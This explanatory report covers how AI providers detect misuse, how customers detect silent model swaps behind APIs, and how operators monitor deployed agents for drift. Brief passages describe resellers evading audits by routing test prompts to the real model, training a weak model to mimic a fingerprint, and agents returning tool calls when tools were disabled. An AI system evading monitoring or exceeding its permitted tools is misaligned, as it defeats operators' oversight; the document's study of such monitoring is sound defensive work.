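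The timing is clearer in a similar case at OpenAI, where detection and response together took less than three months. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July 2026, and the company announced the disruption on 30 September. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. Outsiders can't check most attributions of this kind, and the companies making them compete with the companies they accuse.

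Published cases also can't establish recall, the share of all misuse that is detected, because a provider can only report the misuse it found. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable rather than typical. In a separate study, it examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, but it selected those with enough detail to analyse. These reports are good evidence that certain signals can expose an operation, but they only weakly indicate how often that happens.

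Investigators may also start with very little evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as sources of leads. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts led to a fake think tank with copied academic articles and an index that favored Russia.

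### Requests with both good and harmful uses

The chikungunya application is an example of dual use, meaning the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because two people with opposite intentions may send the same prompt.

Anthropic's September report describes two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and toxins. Both presented much of their work as medical, and related substances do have medical uses. Botulinum toxin is a potential weapon but also treats migraines. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, not to block research on new compounds. Anthropic later banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, and it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

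Context, such as a user's institution, can help identify misuse, but it can also make ordinary work look suspicious. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking everyone at those institutions would have stopped mostly harmless projects.

### Opening capabilities to verified users

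Providers can also base the decision on who is asking. In a verified-access programme, users prove their identity and affiliation and explain what they need. The provider then gives those accounts access to a restricted model or relaxes particular filters for them, but still blocks the same requests from everyone else. It can keep monitoring the accounts and withdraw access later.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to a restricted model so they can find and fix software flaws. Anthropic has announced that it is extending the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The company also argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its models' abilities in advanced biology.

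The main advantage is that the provider no longer has to apply the same threshold to a toxicologist and an anonymous stranger. A strict filter for the public does less damage if legitimate specialists have another way to get access.

However, checking an account doesn't establish who will use it later, and a thief with a stolen key would inherit its permissions. Anthropic also found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its special programmes for education, security research and startups. A real affiliation doesn't prove good intent either, since the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases appear to have worked at real institutions. And a capable researcher without a recognized employer may be refused even if they have good reasons for wanting access.

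### What monitoring costs in privacy

Payment data, timestamps and network addresses can link accounts without anyone reading a conversation. Finding near-identical prompts or understanding a research programme requires stored content, such as the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic keeps for its most capable models. Part of the chikungunya platform's traffic went through a service with a zero-retention agreement, so that content was unavailable for later review.

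That content can be very sensitive. While investigating distillation, Anthropic found names, email addresses, company data and working passwords in conversations that other AI companies had forwarded to Claude. The people who wrote them probably did not know that Anthropic would receive them. The company also writes that providers will gain insight into threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". The same access could expose a law firm's strategy or a patient's diagnosis. Thieves could steal anything the provider has stored, and courts could order the provider to hand it over.

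Shorter retention and strict limits on which employees can read the records reduce this risk. Providers can also study groups of conversations without showing analysts the individual ones. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model summarizes each conversation and is told to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
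3. A model writes a title and a description for each group.
4. The system removes groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Using Clio, an analyst might learn that many people want help with their CVs without the analyst reading any of them. Clio can also reveal coordinated misuse. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

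The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides a lone user with a dangerous and unusual project. Authorized staff have to identify the accounts in a suspicious group to ban them, which removes the anonymity of any innocent users in that group. People read less, but a model still processes every conversation that Clio analyses, so a company that wants no analysis of its prompts would have to keep them out of the system.

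## How can a user tell that the model behind an API has changed?

The shop's agent requests its model by name, and that name can stay the same for months while the model behind it changes. An endpoint is the combination of an API address and a model name. An endpoint change is a change in the model or serving software behind an endpoint that should stay the same. After an endpoint change, the agent might misjudge complaints it used to handle well or fill in refund calls differently, although nobody at the shop has altered anything. The gateway would still block a $4,800 refund, but the shop's pre-launch tests would have covered only the old system.

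### Why an endpoint changes

| What changes | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | The provider trains the model further, or redirects an old name to a newer model |
| Precision of the weights | The provider rounds the weights to fewer bits, known as quantization, to make the model cheaper to run |
| Serving software | An update calculates slightly differently or formats tool calls in another way |
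| Hardware | The provider moves requests to different chips |
| Hidden instructions | Someone edits the system prompt that the provider adds to every request |
| Routing | A reseller sends some or all requests to a cheaper model |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of altered instructions from 2025, all involving Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

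Customers often get no notice when a model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a provider's published evaluations may then describe a different model from the one it serves. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), most detection research assumes that someone has swapped one model for another, but an endpoint's behavior can also change while the provider still considers it the same model.

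### Why identical requests get different answers

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the only two plausible tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities are about 52% and 48% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.01, the first token's probability is more than 99.99%.

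The scores also fluctuate. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the arithmetic. The next request may also run on a different chip. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned varied around steady averages.

One unusual reply is therefore no evidence of a change. The shop would have to collect a set of responses while the agent works well, collect another set later, and compare the two. A two-sample test measures how different the sets are and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large occurring by chance if the endpoint hadn't changed. If the shop treats any p-value below 0.05 as a change, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged endpoint. A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean there is a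 97% probability that the endpoint has changed, because that probability also depends on how common changes are.

### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs can return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 30% becomes −1.20. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers to test for a change:

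1. Send the prompt "x" and request a single token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this *N* times, and collect another *N* responses later.
3. Average each token's log probability over each set. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, *S*.
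5. Pool all the responses, shuffle them into two new groups of *N*, and calculate *S* again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as it was for the real sets.

Here is an invented example with four responses in each set and two tokens, "It" and "Hello":

| Response | "It", first set | "Hello", first set | "It", second set | "Hello", second set |
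|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −0.80 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −0.68 | −1.22 | −0.78 | −1.07 |
| 3 | −0.71 | −1.18 | −0.81 | −1.03 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −1.20 | −0.77 | −1.05 |
| **Average** | **−0.69** | **−1.20** | **−0.79** | **−1.05** |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "It" and 0.15 for "Hello", so *S* = (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only two of them, the real division and the same division with the groups swapped, give an *S* of 0.125 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

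In this example, the probability of "It" has fallen from about 50% to 45%. Someone who could see only the chosen tokens would need more than 1,500 responses in each set to detect that shift 80% of the time. With log probabilities, four responses are enough, because each one includes the probability itself with only a little noise.

### How sensitive the method is

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 variants of five open-weight models by training a model a little further, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They then compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One compares the model's accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions, and the other, model equality testing, compares longer passages of text.

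Each method was rated by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one with an unchanged model. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would have an AUC of 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
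|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking is far cheaper at GPT-4.1's prices, but its interval overlaps with that of the algebra questions, so the overall AUC doesn't clearly show that it detects changes better. The difference was larger for some kinds of change. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were. The models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models have, so the results may not carry over exactly.

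### What hourly monitoring found

The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a threshold of 0.05 would raise a false alarm about once every 20 hours, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

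The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints they monitored, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which may surprise customers who choose an open model because its weights are fixed and public. That figure partly reflects which models the researchers monitored, since only 33 of the endpoints were OpenAI's or xAI's own. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

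Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though Nebius, one of the latter, said it makes changes regularly. The strict rule makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the alerts, but it doesn't show what caused them. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had only changed how its software converts tokens to text.

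The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, returned them. A provider could hide a change by recognizing the "x" requests and always answering them with the old model.

### Tests that need only text

Model equality testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares completions position by position. Suppose two completions from the original model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the endpoint also match at 12, and one from the original model and one from the endpoint match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the endpoint served the original model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the completions gives a p-value, as before.

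With 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt, this test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made) with a median power, or recall, of 77.4%. In summer 2024, the researchers found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Those endpoints are no longer current, but the method is still useful because it works on a customer's own prompts. The shop could run the test on past complaints to learn whether replies to complaints have changed.

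*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, B3IT, which uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same score. At a very low temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time. If the top two tokens are tied, each appears about half the time, and even a small change in the weights can break the tie. At a temperature of 0.01, adding 0.1 to one of two tied scores raises that token's probability from 50% to more than 99.99%.

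B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three samples per prompt. A tied prompt gives three identical answers a quarter of the time by chance, so one prompt isn't enough. All five would do so in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

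On a larger set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. B3IT found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a 23-day test of 53 endpoints, it detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's records confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The endpoint kept its name, so a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed the switch.

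Border inputs are specific to one endpoint, and a user may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. The system sends 800 short requests and converts the responses into lists of numbers that represent their content, which together form a fingerprint. It takes a new fingerprint every few hours, compares it with the first one, and adds up the evidence over time. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

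A user can also compare features of the model's writing, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) distinguished several older models this way in *You've Changed*. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, so they use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for each.

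### Is the reseller serving the right model?

A reseller may have served the wrong model from the start, so a suspicious customer can't trust earlier outputs as a baseline and has to compare with the official API. A reseller can also use a substitute model for only some requests, a practice *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. This saves the reseller less money but is harder to detect.

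In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and only about 37% through the resellers.

One of the cheapest tests relies on models being bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number, each model tends to favour certain ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a method that asks a reseller's model five such multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official model. If the official model picks 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers and the reseller's model picks it in 15 of 50, a standard test for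 comparing counts gives a p-value below 0.0001. The method then combines the five questions' p-values in a way that lets one very strong result outweigh several weak ones.

Across 16 recent models, the test clearly separated nearly all of the 240 possible substitutions from honest service. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right result more than 99.5% of the time. This accuracy depends on an honest reseller using the same settings as the official API. When the researchers told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer directly or in a particular format, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits, even though it was the correct model.

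*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a general weakness of comparing an endpoint with a single reference. An honest provider may use a different temperature, system prompt or serving program, usually without documenting it, and the comparison can't distinguish this from model substitution.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers hardly depend on the settings. They look for obscure numerical facts at the edge of the official model's knowledge. The official model gives the same answer each time, sometimes the same wrong one, while other models tend to give different answers. The auditor first measures how often the official model's answers differ between runs, then flags a reseller only if its answers differ from the official model's significantly more often than that.

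KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a similarly priced or cheaper model and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the correct model, though 16 checks are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 17%. Another 30 checks under varied settings also produced no false alarms, which is more reassuring. In simulations where a reseller used a different model for 15% of requests, an extended version of KBF detected the substitution 95% of the time. On six real platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

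In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with similar questions. They flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, a gap of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag, so one audit is a poor basis for trusting or accusing a reseller.

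The same study found other problems that may matter more to the shop. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did, and at least one charged for them. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions or false accounting, and the customer can't tell which. Four resellers also returned tool calls when tools were turned off in the request, so the shop's program should discard any refund call that arrives when it has disabled the refund tool.

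None of these tests can prove which model answered. A reseller might recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model, and Wu and colleagues cite a method for training a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Regularly changing the questions makes this harder. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a response exist, but they require the provider's cooperation, and according to Chauvin and colleagues, generating one takes several minutes even for a model with 13 billion parameters.

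### Does the change do any harm?

In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alert for an endpoint run by the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched hardware suppliers. The alert correctly signaled a change, but it doesn't show that customers got worse answers. Gao and colleagues found that the distance their test measures accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming tasks.

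To show harm, someone has to measure how well the endpoint performs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this in its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which covers open-weight models because anyone can run them for comparison. The firm hosts its own copy of each model, using the developer's recommended settings, and gives that copy and every commercial endpoint the same three tests:

| Test | Tasks | Repeats |
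|---|---|---|
| Calling tools correctly | 500 | 3 |
| Hard scientific and academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| Finding and combining information in long documents | 25 | 25 |

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* converts each result to a percentage of the reference copy's result, then averages the three percentages to get the index. The repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance, which gives a 95% confidence interval. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its whole interval is under 100.

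Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published in November, reports these results:

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |
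| **Total** | **103** | **24** | |

Chance alone would put only two or three of 103 endpoints below the reference, so most of the 24 shortfalls must be real. The index can easily miss a loss of 2 or 3 points at any of the other 79 endpoints, because its intervals extend about 4 points either side of the score.

Many of the causes were ordinary settings. Some endpoints cut off long answers before the model finished reasoning. On one GLM-5.3 endpoint, such a limit reduced the score on the hard questions from 63.6% to 7.6%. Other endpoints let the model reason less than requested, ended requests too early or mishandled tool calls. Quantization, which customers often suspect, did little measurable damage. All three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints that used 4-bit weights were in line with the 8-bit reference, although a sensitive test such as log-probability tracking would probably detect the difference.

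An average can also hide the problem that matters most to a particular customer. Two Muse Spark Open endpoints matched the reference closely except in tool calling, where they returned text values, such as booking IDs, as numbers. One scored 49.9% on the tool-calling test, which is 84% of the reference's 59.1%. If it had matched the reference exactly on the other two tests, its index would still have been about 95. The same fault could turn the shop's order number "04417" into 4417, and the lookup would fail.

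The index also covers only 8 October to 4 November 2026, and the endpoints may have changed since. The shop could run a cheap change test every hour. Whenever the test raises an alert, the shop could give the agent a fixed set of past complaints for which an employee has recorded the right outcome. A lower score on those would be evidence that the agent had become worse at the shop's own work. Neither a p-value nor a general benchmark can provide that evidence.

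## How is a decline in a deployed system's performance detected?

The refund agent can get worse even if the model behind its endpoint stays the same. Customers may send different complaints, the right answer to a familiar complaint may change, or someone may introduce a fault into the software around the model. Detecting all three requires more than one measurement.

### New complaints, new rules and faulty updates

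Suppose the shop starts selling furniture, and customers write about missing screws and chipped table legs. The refund rules are the same, but the agent may handle these unfamiliar complaints badly. This change in the complaints is called data drift, or covariate shift. If *x* is a complaint with its order details and *y* is the right outcome, the distribution P(*x*) has changed while P(*y* | *x*), the relation between complaints and right outcomes, has not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on data from sunny days, which includes no cars in rain or snow.

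Suppose the shop extends its 30-day refund limit to 60 days for Christmas, but nobody updates the agent's instructions. A complaint about a lamp delivered 45 days ago reads the same as it did in October, but the right answer is now a refund. This is concept drift, a change in P(*y* | *x*). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) separates both kinds of change from label shift, in which the proportions of right outcomes change. A wave of fraud would be label shift if honest and fraudulent claims each looked the same as before.

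An update can also break the agent even when the complaints and the rules stay the same. For example, a new version of the agent program might drop the delivery date from the lookup result. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists other sources of instability, including new model versions, edited prompts and changes to the documents a system searches. Any of these can change a product's behaviour without a visible change in its code.

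| Cause | Comparing inputs over time | Repeating old test cases | Grading new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture complaints | Shows the change, but not whether it does harm | Misses it, because the cases are all old | Shows the harm |
| New refund limit | Misses it | Misses it, and the recorded answers are now wrong | Shows the harm if the graders know the new rule |
| Faulty update | Usually misses it | Shows the harm if a test case triggers the fault | Shows the harm, but later |

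### Measuring a change in inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of how far a set of categories has shifted. For each category, let *p* be its share in a reference period and *q* its share now:

PSI = sum of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*) over all categories

Here is the calculation for three invented categories of complaint:

| Complaint | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
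|---|---|---|---|
| Item damaged | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Delivery late | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Customer changed their mind | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.063** |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a study of credit scoring, cites criticism that these limits ignore the sample size and the number of categories. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives a threshold that takes both into account. With three categories and a 5% significance level, a shift is statistically significant if the PSI exceeds 5.991 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples:

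| Complaints in each sample | Smallest significant PSI | Is 0.063 significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.120 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | Yes |

With 100 complaints in each sample, a PSI of 0.11 could be due to chance, even though it counts as a moderate change under the rule of thumb. With 10,000, the shop's monthly total, the test would flag shifts too small to matter, so the shop needs to decide separately how large a shift is worth investigating.

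The PSI is also undefined if a category is empty in one of the samples, since the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when some categories are small. If a model sorts the complaints into categories, a change to that model can raise the PSI even though customers are writing the same things as before.

### Repeating the same test cases

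The shop can also use its fixed set of past complaints to detect a faulty update, by giving them to the agent before and after each change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that it matters how the results are compared. Suppose the old version decides 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one 880:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
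|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 10 | 90 |

Both versions were tested on the same cases, so only the 40 on which they disagree help show whether the new version is worse. If the versions were equally good, each of those 40 would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance that 30 or more would go against the new version is about 0.1%. This calculation is a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). Treating 90% and 88% as results from two unrelated samples would instead give a drop of this size about an 8% probability of occurring by chance.

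With this method, Kübler and colleagues could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. They also recommend removing cases whose results are unlikely to change, since running them uses compute but adds no evidence. On one benchmark, they could drop almost half the questions and keep most of the informative ones.

Tests of agents have an extra source of noise, because an agent runs programs and waits for other systems. Anthropic notes that two agents with different computing resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". If a test database is slow one evening and the agent's lookups time out, the score may fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

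### When the right answer comes late or never

Past complaints can't show how well the agent handles furniture or the Christmas rule, so someone has to establish the right outcome for new cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that testing for concept drift requires correct answers for cases that arise after deployment, which are expensive and slow to obtain. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues ran also named missing reference data as a barrier, along with the difficulty of detecting drift and the work of tracking performance over long periods. They wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far performance may deviate before someone reviews the system.

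The shop may discover a fraudulent refund weeks later, when the same customer tries again. But a customer who is wrongly refused may shop elsewhere, and the shop will never learn of the mistake. If the shop counts only the errors it discovers, an agent that refuses too many valid claims could appear to be doing well.

The shop can avoid this by having an employee recheck a random sample of closed cases, including refusals. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a larger version of this check, in which people grade about 300 generated explanations a week. The sample covers explanations that an automatic grader passed, sent back for revision or rejected, with extra items from the newer part of the catalogue, where drift is most likely.

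In a simple random sample of 300 cases with 90% correct, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. One week's sample would reveal a fall to 80% but could easily miss a fall to 88%. Early evidence can partly replace the missing answers. For example, the shop might count how many customers reopen a case within two weeks, after checking on older cases that this number rises when the agent makes more mistakes.

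### Why hourly checks raise constant false alarms

If performance hasn't changed, an operator who tests separate data every hour at the 5% level has a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of at least one false alarm a day. False alarms are also frequent when the tests use overlapping data. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common practice, in which a monitor repeats a 5% test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

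An e-process allows someone to check after every case without accumulating false alarms. It keeps a running score of the evidence, which works like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose the shop accepts wrong decisions in 10% of cases and wants to know if the rate has risen to 20%. An employee rechecks randomly chosen cases one at a time:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. For a wrong decision, multiply the score by 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.
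3. For a right decision, multiply it by 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.89, which equals 1 before rounding, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. In general, setting the alarm at a score of 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same threshold for a monitor that follows a model's answer step by step.

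Here is how the score might develop after a real decline:

| Cases rechecked | Wrong decisions so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 29.9 |

This stream happens to contain slightly more errors than expected. At an error rate of exactly 20%, an alarm would typically come after about 70 cases.

In the simple version, the score shrinks during a long healthy period. After 200 cases with a 10% error rate, it would be around 0.0007, and a decline that began then would take about 230 more cases to trigger the alarm. Li reduces this problem by adjusting the size of each bet according to earlier results.

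CUSUM, an older method from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, instead resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts quickly even after a year of good performance, but it loses the lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. The operator chooses a threshold that makes such alarms rare enough. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

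### When the grader changes

Employees can't recheck 10,000 cases a month, so many companies have a second language model grade the first one's work. At the prices Li measured, 10,000 short grading calls would cost about $2 with a cheap model and $16 with a strong one. But the scores are useful only if their meaning stays the same, and it can change in two ways.

*PromptOps* (2026) notes that a grader whose judgments match people's well at first can diverge from them as user behavior or company policies change. The shop's grader, for example, would mark correct Christmas refunds as mistakes if it were not updated with the 60-day limit.

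The grading model may also change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. A company that used the scores to select the best 30% would have replaced 59% of its selection after switching versions. The same Mistral version still distinguished good work from bad in a code-review test, so a grader that works for one task may fail on another.

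The remedy depends on how the new version of the grader differs from the old one. If it is uniformly more lenient, its scores only need to be corrected. If it ranks cases in a different order, someone has to score the old cases again. If it gives almost every case the same score, it is useless for grading those cases. Zhang and Yang propose auditing about 200 grading calls before a company adopts the new version, to find out which of these changes has occurred.

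For continuous use, Li adds a fixed set of old replies that people have already graded. The current grader rescores one of them after every few live cases. These replies never change, so a decline in the agent can't affect their scores, and a persistent shift in those scores suggests that the grader has changed. One e-process monitors the live scores and another monitors the fixed set. If the alarm for the fixed set comes first, or soon after the alarm for live cases, the system attributes the change to the grader.

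Li tested this on 1,200-item streams from two public datasets, with 200 fixed replies and 60 runs per condition. When the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed it to the product. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the live scores, as a real decline would. With a long enough waiting period, the system correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

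Cutting back on the fixed set can make this method unreliable. With only 50 replies and one rescoring every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed a simulated change in the grader to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Even with all 200 replies, it detected only 41 of 60 real declines in the product on the first dataset and 56 of 60 on the second. If the company changes its standard for a good reply, people have to grade the fixed set again.

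### Retries, corrections and complaints

Users often react to a bad answer before anyone grades it. They rephrase the question, correct the agent, ask to speak to a person or complain. The shop can count these reactions, and refunds that employees reverse, in its traces at almost no cost.

The counts are hard to interpret, though. More customers may ask for a person because a courier has lost a lorryload of parcels. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. A sudden rise in complaints is a reason to recheck cases, but the agent may have problems even when complaints are steady.

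Changes in an agent's behaviour can also provide evidence. Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (InfoQ, 2026). She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. She could measure this without knowing the right answer to each task. The refund agent might similarly start issuing refunds after fewer lookups. That could mean carelessness or greater efficiency, so the shop would still have to check some of the results.

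### September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

Two of Anthropic's published investigations show how these signals performed in practice. In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve its models:

| Bug | Began | Traffic affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
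| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September |
| Servers produced corrupted text | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| Servers sometimes lost the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 and 12 September |

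The misdirected requests went to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers. In the second case, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer.

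The third bug was the hardest to find. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely candidates for the next token, and for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong ones. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

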